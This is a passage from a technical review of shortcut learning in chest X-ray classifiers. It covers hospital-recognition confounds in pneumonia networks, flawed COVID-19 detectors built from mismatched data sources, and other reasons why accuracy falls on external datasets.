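A doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, so the relevant figure for her is 0.805. Relying on the 0.931 would also mislead her about missed diagnoses. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the pneumonia films in the mixed test set, the network correctly left 71% of the healthy films unflagged. Even if it flagged none of the healthy Mount Sinai films, it must have left at least 63% of the healthy NIH films unflagged to reach that total. But with the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia on NIH films alone, it left only 23% of the healthy films unflagged. The mixed-set threshold must therefore have missed more than 5% of pneumonia at NIH, even though overall sensitivity was 95%.

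In the last of the five comparisons, the score falls from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 in Indiana, the largest fall in the study. But the internal score includes comparisons between films from different hospitals, and the Indiana score can't, because all its films come from one source. The Indiana score is higher than both within-hospital scores, 0.805 and 0.733. The gap is good evidence that the network scored higher on the mixed test by recognising the hospital, but it does little to show that the network worked worse in Indiana than in New York.

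The size of the gap also does not show which network performs best on new patients. At Indiana, the pooled network had the largest gap but the highest score, while the network trained at NIH had the smallest gap and the lowest score. However, with 39 positive films, the three estimates are too imprecise to rank the networks reliably.

### How easily a network can recognise the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can recognise which hospital a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to predict this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana films (95.59%).

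Heatmaps showed that the corners of the image were especially influential. Technicians place a small metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. But the token was not necessary for identifying where a film came from. The researchers divided the network's final map of each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. However, each region also draws on pixels well outside it, which weakens this evidence.

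Later studies removed parts of the images and reached the same conclusion. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took the four large public chest X-ray collections and erased everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels. A network still identified the source collection for 99% of the images. Given only the outlines of the organs, it was right about 89% of the time, which suggests that some of the clues come from the patients' bodies or positioning rather than the machines. Rafferty and Rajan also report a near-perfect source classifier for these four collections.

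At Mount Sinai, the network could even identify the department where a portable film was taken. It distinguished ward films from emergency department films without error, on 5,805 and 449 test films respectively. Zech and colleagues later inspected the images by hand and traced this result to differences in equipment and storage. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm films with inverted colours, so air looked white, and those films also carried distinctive text. The team had not noticed these differences before seeing the network's result, although they are obvious when the files are opened.

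Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier could have used the inverted colours as a shortcut, but not a very useful one. If those rates hold for all 31,076 portable films with a recorded department, ranking the films by department alone gives an AUC of only 0.51, because so few came from the emergency department.

Whether a film came from a portable machine was a better clue. The same rates imply that about 17% of the other Mount Sinai films, most of which were not portable, showed pneumonia. Ranking all the hospital's films by whether they belonged to the portable group would then give an AUC of about 0.60. The classifier could therefore have achieved its internal score of 0.802 at Mount Sinai partly by recognising the look of portable films.

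Janizek and Erion (2020) studied a related clue, the direction of the X-ray beam, in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. The beam usually passes from front to back through a patient in bed, and from back to front through a standing patient. A pneumonia classifier they trained to disregard this difference did better at other hospitals than an ordinary one, which is some evidence that ordinary classifiers were using it.

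### Changing how well the hospital predicts pneumonia

To test whether networks used the hospital to diagnose pneumonia, and did not merely recognise it, Zech and colleagues assembled five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall, 5% of each cohort had pneumonia, and men and women were equally likely to have it. Only the division of the ill patients between the two hospitals changed. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, and tested it on held-out films with the same division and on the Indiana films:

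| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

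(The third column follows from the prevalences, by the same calculation as for the 0.857.)

When the two hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the internal and Indiana scores were nearly equal (P = 0.88). In all four skewed cohorts, the internal score was significantly higher than both the internal score in the balanced cohort and the score at Indiana. In the original data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, a ratio between those in the first two rows.

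This is much better evidence than the five natural comparisons, where any difference between the hospitals could have caused a fall in score. Here the hospitals, labelling rules, cohort sizes, overall prevalence and Indiana films are the same in every row. The rows differ in how well the hospital predicts pneumonia, and the internal score rises as that prediction improves.

The internal score rose when the cohort was skewed so that nearly all the ill patients came from Mount Sinai, and also when nearly all came from NIH. A network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia would improve in both cases. The skew also changed which ill patients the network had to find, but this could explain only the Mount Sinai rise, because pneumonia seems to be easier to detect on Mount Sinai films than on NIH films.

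The column for Indiana is less conclusive. All four skewed cohorts have lower scores there than the balanced one, which fits the idea that the networks learned to recognise the hospital at the expense of the disease. But the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and every score in the column depends on the same 39 positive films, so the agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it seems. The published P values compare each network's internal score with its Indiana score, not the Indiana scores with one another. If the fall is real, it could also come from a shortage of examples, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiments, because the skewed cohorts contain few ill patients from one of the two hospitals.

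### Pooling hospitals since 2018

The experiment suggests caution about a common remedy, training on data from more hospitals. In the natural data, pooling did no obvious harm at Indiana, where the pooled network had the highest estimate. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested the remedy much more widely, using pairs of the four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They calculated accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals, and reported the lowest of the four results rather than an average.

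In 47 of 108 cases, adding films from the second hospital lowered this worst accuracy, even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients who would be classified correctly by a guess based on their hospital and fell for the rest. A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut would produce this pattern. Compton and colleagues also found that networks trained only to detect disease had internal features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

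Performance usually dropped more when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. Adding many films from healthy patients tends to lower all of a network's outputs, so more patients with the disease score below the threshold. Part of the drop may therefore be unrelated to shortcuts.

Compton and colleagues also removed healthy films until both hospitals had the same prevalence, much as in the balanced cohort of the 2018 study. This helped in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but in 12 of those 45, a network trained only on the first hospital's films still did at least as well.

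## COVID-19 detectors built from mismatched sources

In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was almost thirty times as common at one hospital as at the other. Many COVID-19 detectors published in 2020 had a more extreme version of the same problem. Their positive X-rays came from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources also separated positive X-rays from negative ones.

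### How the fault arose and how common it was

Early in the pandemic, hospitals had released very few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so researchers used GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. For negative images they used older collections such as ChestX-ray14, which ends in 2015 and so cannot contain a case of COVID-19. As a result, every positive X-ray was newer than every negative one, had been processed with different software, and usually came from a different hospital.

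A network trained on such data can reach an internal AUC of 1 just by recognising the source. The usual remedies don't work here. Researchers can't balance prevalence between two sources when one has only ill patients and the other has none. Some methods train a network to ignore an image's source, but here the network would have to ignore the diagnosis too, because source and diagnosis are the same variable, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

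Sometimes the two sources differed in obvious ways. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, describe a popular combination in which the COVID-19 patients were of all ages but the comparison patients, who had pneumonia, were all children. A network could do well on this data by telling children from adults.

The best-known survey of these models, *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts and colleagues, 2021), covered papers from January to early October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after checking quality, and judged that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. According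 to Haynes and colleagues, the review also found that 16 papers used children's X-rays as controls and that 29 of a group of 37 papers had no external validation.

*Harnessing Machine Learning in Early COVID-19 Detection and Prognosis*, a 2023 review of 66 studies, gives a better idea of how common mismatched sources were than the verdict on the 62 models, which combines many kinds of flaw. In 64% of the studies, researchers used public data that others had collected. The COVID-19 images came most often from GitHub-COVID and the other images most often from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. In 71% of the studies, researchers had gathered the cases and controls separately instead of drawing both from one defined group of patients.

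Some of the resulting papers were very influential. Haynes and colleagues give the example of DarkCovidNet, which was trained on 127 COVID-19 images and had a reported accuracy of about 98%. The paper describing it has more than 2,000 citations.

### Two datasets with the same fault

DeGrave and colleagues investigated what COVID-19 detection networks had learned, in a study posted as a preprint in October 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Most other teams had released instructions for building their networks but not the trained networks themselves, and the same instructions can produce somewhat different networks. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a representative network and varied it, eventually auditing hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

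They assembled two datasets. The mixed dataset followed common practice, taking its negatives from ChestX-ray14 and its positives from GitHub-COVID. The Spanish dataset was meant to be cleaner. Its negatives came from PadChest and its positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which was collected at several hospitals in the same region of Spain. The same research team had published both collections.

| | ChestX-ray14 | GitHub-COVID | PadChest | BIMCV-COVID-19+ |
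|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Mixed | Mixed | Spanish | Spanish |
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 408 | 96,270 | 1,596 |
| Positive for COVID-19 | 0% | 76.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| Beam from front to back | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |

(GitHub-COVID does contain 96 films without COVID-19, but they make up less than 0.1% of the mixed dataset's negatives. Ranking the films by source alone would still give an AUC above 0.999.)

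They trained a network on each dataset, tested it on held-out patients from the same dataset, and then tested it on the other one. The preprint gives these AUCs, with the standard deviation over repeated runs:

| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC | Share of the AUC above 0.5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dataset | 0.992 ± 0.006 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 47% |
| Spanish dataset | 0.995 ± 0.003 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 60% |

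DeGrave and colleagues write that the network trained on the mixed dataset lost half its predictive performance. This is correct if performance is measured from 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, as in the last column.

The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to offer fewer shortcuts, but the network trained on it lost even more performance. Its two sources shared a region and a publisher, but this was evidently not enough to prevent shortcuts. PadChest came from one hospital and ended in 2017, while the COVID-19 films came from several hospitals and were necessarily taken later.

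The internal score on the Spanish dataset was suspicious even before the external test. The positive labels there came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have X-rays that look normal. If a share $q$ of the positive films look just like films of uninfected people, then a classifier that reads only the signs of disease has to guess on those, and its AUC cannot exceed

$$(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

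An AUC of 0.995 therefore requires $q$ to be at most 1%. Haynes and colleagues cite a report in which radiologists detected only 64% of cases from chest X-rays. If the X-rays of the other 36% showed no signs of the disease, the highest possible AUC would be 0.82. This is only a rough guide, because a network may detect signs that radiologists miss, but it is far below 0.995.

### Ruling out other explanations for the fall

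A network that uses genuine signs of disease can still do badly on films from elsewhere, although DeGrave and colleagues expect such a network to do well and therefore take the fall in performance as a sign of shortcuts. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network on 300 films, half of which showed COVID-19. All the films came from one hospital and one model of Fujifilm machine, so neither could help the network predict the diagnosis.

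The AUC still fell by 0.098 on films from the same model of machine at a second hospital. It fell by 0.189 on that hospital's Carestream machine, which processes images differently, and by 0.335, to the level of guessing, on its General Electric machine, which also converts X-ray exposure into brightness on a different scale. Each test set had only 94 films. A network can thus do no better than guessing on a new machine even if it didn't use the old one as a shortcut, so further evidence is needed to explain a fall like the ones in the COVID-19 study.

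DeGrave and colleagues began with three rival explanations.

One possible explanation for the gap between internal and external performance was that the network was too complex, since some earlier work had suggested that large networks are especially prone to learning misleading links. To test this, the researchers trained two simpler models, AlexNet, which is an older network, and a logistic regression on 1,024 general-purpose features from a network trained on everyday photographs. These models had internal AUCs of 0.75 to 0.93 and external AUCs of 0.49 to 0.70. Since the gap remained, the original network's complexity could not have caused it.

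The original network predicted 14 other findings along with COVID-19, but this did not cause its drop in performance. A version that predicted only COVID-19 also fell, from 0.990 to 0.74 when trained on the mixed dataset and from 0.998 to 0.62 when trained on the Spanish one, so the extra outputs may even have helped.

The most important explanation was that the label meant different things in the two datasets. People publish X-rays in journals because they show something, so the positive films in GitHub-COVID probably showed clear signs, whereas a positive film in the Spanish dataset might show none. This would be concept shift, and it could lower the external score even of a network that did not rely on artefacts. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish films, counting a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The network trained with these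 labels had an internal AUC of 0.973 and an external AUC of 0.74.

The external score had been 0.70 with the old labels, so the mismatch may account for some of the gap, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Most of the gap remained. (The internal score probably fell because the films without visible signs now counted as negative, and the source no longer matched the label perfectly.)

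DeGrave and colleagues conclude that misleading links are the best remaining explanation. This is reasonable, but they had not ruled out the kind of effect that Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues later measured, in which images from new machines differ from those the network was trained on. To rule it out, they needed evidence about what the network was using.

### Looking for the clues

To find candidates, they drew saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares a film $x$ with many COVID-negative training films $x'$. For each one it blends $x'$ gradually into $x$, and at each stage measures how much the network's output $f$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. The importance of the pixel is the average

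$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (all $x'$) to 1 (all $x$).

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the positive and negative sources. The maps also highlighted arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look at any of these features for signs of COVID-19.

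Viviano and colleagues found that a saliency map can be a poor guide to how well a network generalises. DeGrave and colleagues checked their own saliency maps by replacing the 10% of pixels ranked most important in each of 100 radiographs. This changed the network's output more than replacing random pixels did, so the maps did identify pixels that affected the output. But the maps could not show why those pixels mattered, because a bright patch over the heart might reflect the heart itself, the patient's posture or the direction of the beam.

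The next method started from the data instead of the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of image generators (a CycleGAN), one to turn a negative film into a convincing positive one and the other to do the reverse. Two further networks tried to tell the generated films from real ones, which pushed the generators to reproduce every difference they could find between the two groups. To stop the generators from simply inventing a new patient, the training also penalised them if a film that went through both did not come back unchanged:

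$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

Here $G$ makes negative films $x$ look positive, and $F$ makes positive films $y$ look negative.

When the generators made a film positive, they clouded both lungs, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19. They also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class, so the classifiers must have been using features that the generators had changed. But the generators had changed the lungs and the markers together, so this experiment could not separate their effects on the classifiers.

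### Swapping the markers

To separate them, DeGrave and colleagues edited one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film, leaving the lungs unchanged. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If the network had been reacting to any change in the image, swapping random patches would have changed its output about as much as swapping the markers did.

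They also tested the shoulders, which tended to sit at the very top of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones. They moved the shoulders of a negative film to its top corners, and compared this with moving random patches there. The network's output is in log-odds, which the table also converts to probabilities:

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 | Probability | Random patches with a larger effect |
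|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative film's shoulders move to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

(The last column follows from the published p-values, which are $(r+1)/(n+1)$ for $r$ larger effects among $n$ patches.)

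Changing a letter in the corner of the negative film raised the classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one in two. The patient, hospital, machine and label were all unchanged, so none of the other explanations for the fall in external performance applies. This is direct evidence for premise 2, that the classifier uses the link between artefact and disease, and it does not depend on a second dataset.

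The typical size of the effect is less certain, because the numbers in the table come from individual films. The network still firmly classified the positive film as positive with the wrong marker, so it was using other features too. The swaps also do not show how much of the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 was due to markers.

### Clues that work in both datasets

Besides the suspected clues that stopped working on the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues looked for clues that might continue to work there and so inflate the external score. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and tested them on both datasets. The external AUCs were all at least 0.949. They also found that the difference in shoulder position was present in both datasets.

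A clue helps on the second dataset only if the network can still detect it there and it still points towards the same diagnosis. The characteristics of the four collections show whether it did:

| Clue | AUC from the clue alone, mixed dataset | AUC from the clue alone, Spanish dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is a man | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Beam from front to back | 0.43 | 0.77 |

(These are approximate for the mixed dataset, because the published shares cover all of GitHub-COVID, including the films without COVID-19.)

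Men were more common among the positives in both datasets, by 7.7 percentage points each time, so a network that used sex would have gained a little on either. A front-to-back beam was associated with COVID-19 in the Spanish dataset but with its absence in the mixed one, so a network that had learned this clue from one dataset would have been misled on the other. The age difference also reversed, since the positives were older than the negatives in the mixed dataset and younger in the Spanish one. The position of the shoulders is therefore the most plausible clue to have raised the external scores noticeably, but the study does not measure its contribution.

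DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of it was lost on the other dataset and some of the rest may have come from clues the two datasets shared. They may well be right, but an AUC does not divide into separate contributions. In the four-hospital example, the useless marker reduced the classifier's AUC at hospital 2 to 0.65, although the shadow alone would have given 0.80. A network that relies on misleading markers in new films can likewise score lower than it would using only the signs of disease in the lungs. The external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the networks detect those signs.

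### The 2020 designs on later data

These detectors are now mostly of historical interest, and few of them reached hospitals. But hospitals have since released collections in which the positive and negative images come from the same source, so researchers can test how well the old designs work.

Haynes and colleagues trained several networks on a typical small dataset of the time, with 184 COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID and 5,000 negatives from CheXpert. The negatives measured at most 500 pixels a side and the positives up to 3,500, so even image sharpness was a clue to the label. They then tested the networks on films from two clinical collections, one drawn from several countries and the other from a single hospital in Granada, with 426 positive and 426 negative films from the same period.

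They also covered the lungs on the internal test films with a black box. A network that detects COVID-19 from the lungs should then do no better than guessing. For comparison, they put a box in a random place:

| Network | Internal AUC | Several countries | Granada | Random box | Lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| DenseNet, first trained on everyday photographs | 0.946 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
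| DenseNet, first trained on other chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet, first trained on other chest X-rays, including COVID-19 cases | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |

DarkCovidNet had a perfect internal score but performed close to chance at Granada. With the lungs hidden it still scored 0.842, so it could identify most of the "COVID-19" films from the rest of the image. The network with by far the worst internal score, 0.629, did much better than DarkCovidNet on both clinical collections.

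The occlusion test is imperfect because the box had to fit over each patient's lungs, so its size or position might carry information. The result for the network in the third row is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that network scored only 0.597 with a random box and its score had little room to fall. But covering the lungs and testing on other datasets support the same conclusion for all four networks, and the two tests are unlikely to share the same weaknesses.

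The network in the last row had an advantage because it had already learned from more than 3,000 COVID-19 images in a private clinical collection. Before further training, however, it scored only 0.618 and 0.637 on the two clinical collections. Training it further on the small mismatched dataset raised these scores to 0.825 and 0.772. Mismatched data can apparently still improve a network, provided that it has already learned enough about chest X-rays to avoid relying on the easiest clue.

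### Contrast, sharpness and same-hospital data

One might hope to solve the problem by cropping out the markers and arrows. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked at clues that would survive this, because they run through the whole image, lungs included. Contrast and sharpness vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the intensive care experiment.)

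To build a network that could detect only contrast, the researchers took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, split them at random into two equal groups, changed the contrast of one group, and trained the network to tell the groups apart. The X-rays were all normal and the split was random, so the network had no other consistent difference to learn. They trained a second network in the same way for sharpness, and called the two networks "shortcut detectives".

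Each detective then had to pass two checks on COVID-19 films from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group in Michigan whose positive and negative films came from the same hospitals and the same months. On the original films it should not be able to separate the positives from the negatives, and the AUCs were 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. After the researchers had altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, it should separate them perfectly, and it did. The first check is important because COVID-19 clouds the lungs, which could in principle change the contrast of the film. The result suggests that the contrast detective was not picking up the disease by accident. (The 0.56 for sharpness is slightly above chance, so small deviations elsewhere don't mean much.)

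Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to four other COVID-19 collections. COVIDx is a large public dataset put together by computer scientists, and medical professionals had assembled the other three. They also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films, and tested both on those three collections:

| | COVIDx | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV, Spain | MIDRC, many institutions |
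|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detective, AUC | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Sharpness detective, AUC | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Classifier trained on COVIDx, AUC | 1.00 (internal) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained on Henry Ford films, AUC | not reported | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A network trained without any COVID-19 cases could separate the positive and negative films in COVIDx with an AUC above 0.8. The classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on its internal test and about 0.6 elsewhere. The one trained on Henry Ford films had an internal AUC of only 0.78, but this fell very little at the other institutions. The two training sets were of similar size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

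The detectives show that contrast and sharpness were available as clues in COVIDx, but not that the COVIDx classifier used them. COVIDx may also have contained other shortcuts, and nobody corrected the contrast and retested the classifier. The comparison with Henry Ford still supports the practical lesson most researchers have drawn from 2020, which is to take positive and negative films from the same hospitals in the same period. An internal AUC of 0.78 is well below the near-perfect scores of that year, but it is close to the rough ceiling of 0.82 and is probably a much better indication of what a chest X-ray can reveal about COVID-19.

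The Spanish films also illustrate the effect of taking positive and negative films from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues had only the positive films and took negative ones from PadChest, and their network failed on films from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the Spanish collection that also had 5,050 negative films from the pandemic period, and in that version contrast and sharpness gave little indication of the diagnosis.

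Realistic synthetic X-rays could reintroduce this fault. Zhang and colleagues tested their contrast-based detector on 1,000 real normal films and 943 synthetic ones. Its AUC was 0.05, meaning that it separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. If developers used synthetic films to make up a shortage in only one class, contrast would again be a clue to the diagnosis.

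## Other reasons why accuracy falls on a second dataset

DeGrave and colleagues tested several rival explanations before concluding that their COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts. Most published external tests include no such checks and report only two scores, one for each dataset, with the second usually lower. The drop alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because several ordinary causes can also lower scores at a second hospital.

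### How common falls are

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 of them included any external validation, and 109 of those used data from another institution. In 77 cases the reviewers could compare the internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 cases the drop was 10% or less.

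The 6% is a rough figure. The largest group of studies in the review tested models that outline organs or tumours rather than diagnose disease. These studies usually reported the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap, and a 6% loss in Dice is not equivalent to a 6% loss in AUC. Kelly and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because many of the published models did well on both internal and external data. If teams whose models did much worse at a second hospital tended not to publish, the true average fall is larger.

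A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of shortcuts if classifiers without shortcuts often fall too. Suppose that half of all classifiers rely on an artefact, and that 90% of these score lower on external data, but so do 70% of the others. A fall then raises the probability that a classifier relies on an artefact from 50% to only 56%. If just 10% of the others scored lower, the probability would rise to 90%. Nobody knows the real rates, because nobody has established which of the 77 models relied on artefacts. Some of them surely did, so the 6% doesn't measure what happens without shortcuts. A loss of 44% is more alarming than one of 6%, but the other causes can produce large falls as well.

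### Labels that follow different rules

A classifier can score worse on a second dataset because the films were labelled by a different rule, even if it reads them as well as before. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that this is the main problem with chest X-rays and matters more than differences between the images. They trained networks on each of the four large public collections and tested them on the others and on some smaller ones, for up to 18 shared labels.

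How well the networks worked on other datasets depended heavily on the finding. Those for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema) and pleural effusion did best. Those for "infiltration", a vague term for a hazy patch in the lung, did worst, and their predictions were inverted between PadChest and ChestX-ray14. For pneumonia, networks trained on other collections did poorly on ChestX-ray14 but well on the rest, while the network trained on ChestX-ray14 did poorly.

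Cohen and colleagues reason that if only the images had changed, it would be odd for more than half of the findings to carry over well while the rest varied so much. This is a fair point but not decisive, because a change in the images can affect some findings more than others. Blur, for example, can hide a small nodule but leave an enlarged heart visible. Shortcuts can also differ by finding, since a chest drain is a clue to pneumothorax but not to an enlarged heart.

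Their better evidence is that when other readers relabelled some of the ChestX-ray14 films, the new pneumonia labels agreed with the original ones at an F1 of only 10%, so no network could match both sets.

The remedy for inconsistent labels depends on whether the inconsistency comes from the labelling software or from the radiologists. The two programs that labelled the MIMIC-CXR reports disagreed on at most 0.6% of the definite labels for any finding. Cohen and colleagues infer that the software is consistent and that the problem is disagreement between radiologists, so better software may not help. But the programs' agreement doesn't rule out software error, because both can make the same mistake.

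Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 films from each collection for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels in a collection, and with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the written reports. The report agreed with the radiologist rather than the label in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and 61 of 71 in MIMIC-CXR. The three categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74, so they seem to have counted a few films twice. One film was labelled "pneumonia" although its report described no definite sign of it. In this sample, the labelling software caused most of the errors.

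The effect of wrong labels on AUC is easy to work out if the mistakes have nothing to do with how the film looks. Let $a$ be the share of films labelled positive that are really negative, and $b$ the share of films labelled negative that are really positive. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Label errors can lower the measured AUC even when the films are no different. If a classifier has a true AUC of 0.90, but half of the second hospital's positive labels are wrong and all its negative labels are right, the measured AUC is 0.70.

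Real labelling mistakes are less random than this. If only 59% of the positive labels in MIMIC-CXR are right, the formula gives a maximum AUC of about 0.80. Yet six of the seven networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on MIMIC-CXR scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on its own labels. The small sample may have made the labels look worse than they are, but the networks had probably also learned to predict some of the mistakes. A program that mishandles phrases like "no pneumonia" will mostly mislabel patients whose doctors suspected pneumonia, and those patients' X-rays may look different from the rest. A network that has learned to predict such mistakes will lose that advantage when it is tested on labels from another source.

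Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest measurement of the effect of labels in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, because they changed only the labels. They took 650 films from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the films without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists then labelled the reports without seeing the films.

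Labels based on the films often disagreed with labels based on the radiologists' reports. Of 794 findings labelled positive from the films, 469 (59%) were labelled negative from the reports. Of 618 findings labelled positive from the reports, 245 (40%) were labelled negative from the films. Radiologists writing a report know why the patient came in, and they use this to decide whether a white area is an infection or something else.

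Fytas and colleagues then scored the same networks on the same films against each set of labels. For lung opacity (any abnormal white area), the mean AUC was 0.77 against the labels from the films and 0.73 to 0.74 against those from the reports. For consolidation, it was 0.77 and 0.71. A team that used film labels for its own dataset and report labels for the second would see the AUC fall by 0.03 to 0.06 even if the patients, machines and classifier stayed the same. That is a good part of the fall that published studies typically report.

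Changing the labels can also change which network looks best. For pleural effusion, the networks' rankings under the two sets of labels were nearly the same, with a correlation of about 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among networks pretrained on images and text together and then fine-tuned for diagnosis.

Differences in labelling do not explain every fall in accuracy. When DeGrave and colleagues matched the meaning of their COVID-19 labels more closely, most of the gap in accuracy remained.

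### Patients who are harder to diagnose

In the four-hospital example, a shadow on the lung appeared in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the classifier that used only the shadow had an AUC of 0.80 everywhere. Suppose another hospital sees patients earlier in the disease, so that only 60% of the ill have the shadow. With a single yes-or-no sign, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P(\text{shadow}\mid\text{ill})-P(\text{shadow}\mid\text{healthy})\right)$$

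so it falls from 0.80 to 0.70. This classifier has never used an artefact.

If the technicians at this hospital use their markers exactly as those at hospital 1 do, the accuracy of the classifier that relies on both the marker and the shadow falls only from 0.954 to 0.936. The fall is small because the classifier needs the shadow only when the marker is inconclusive. Anyone who treated the size of the fall as a measure of reliance on artefacts would therefore pick the wrong classifier as the one that relies on them.

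A classifier's accuracy can differ widely between groups of patients in the same dataset. Rafferty and Rajan split their CheXpert test X-rays by age and found that the network's AUC was 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64, 0.75 for older patients and 0.60 for younger ones. About a third of their CheXpert patients were over 65, compared with almost two thirds in PadChest. A different mix of ages at a second hospital could therefore lower the score by itself.

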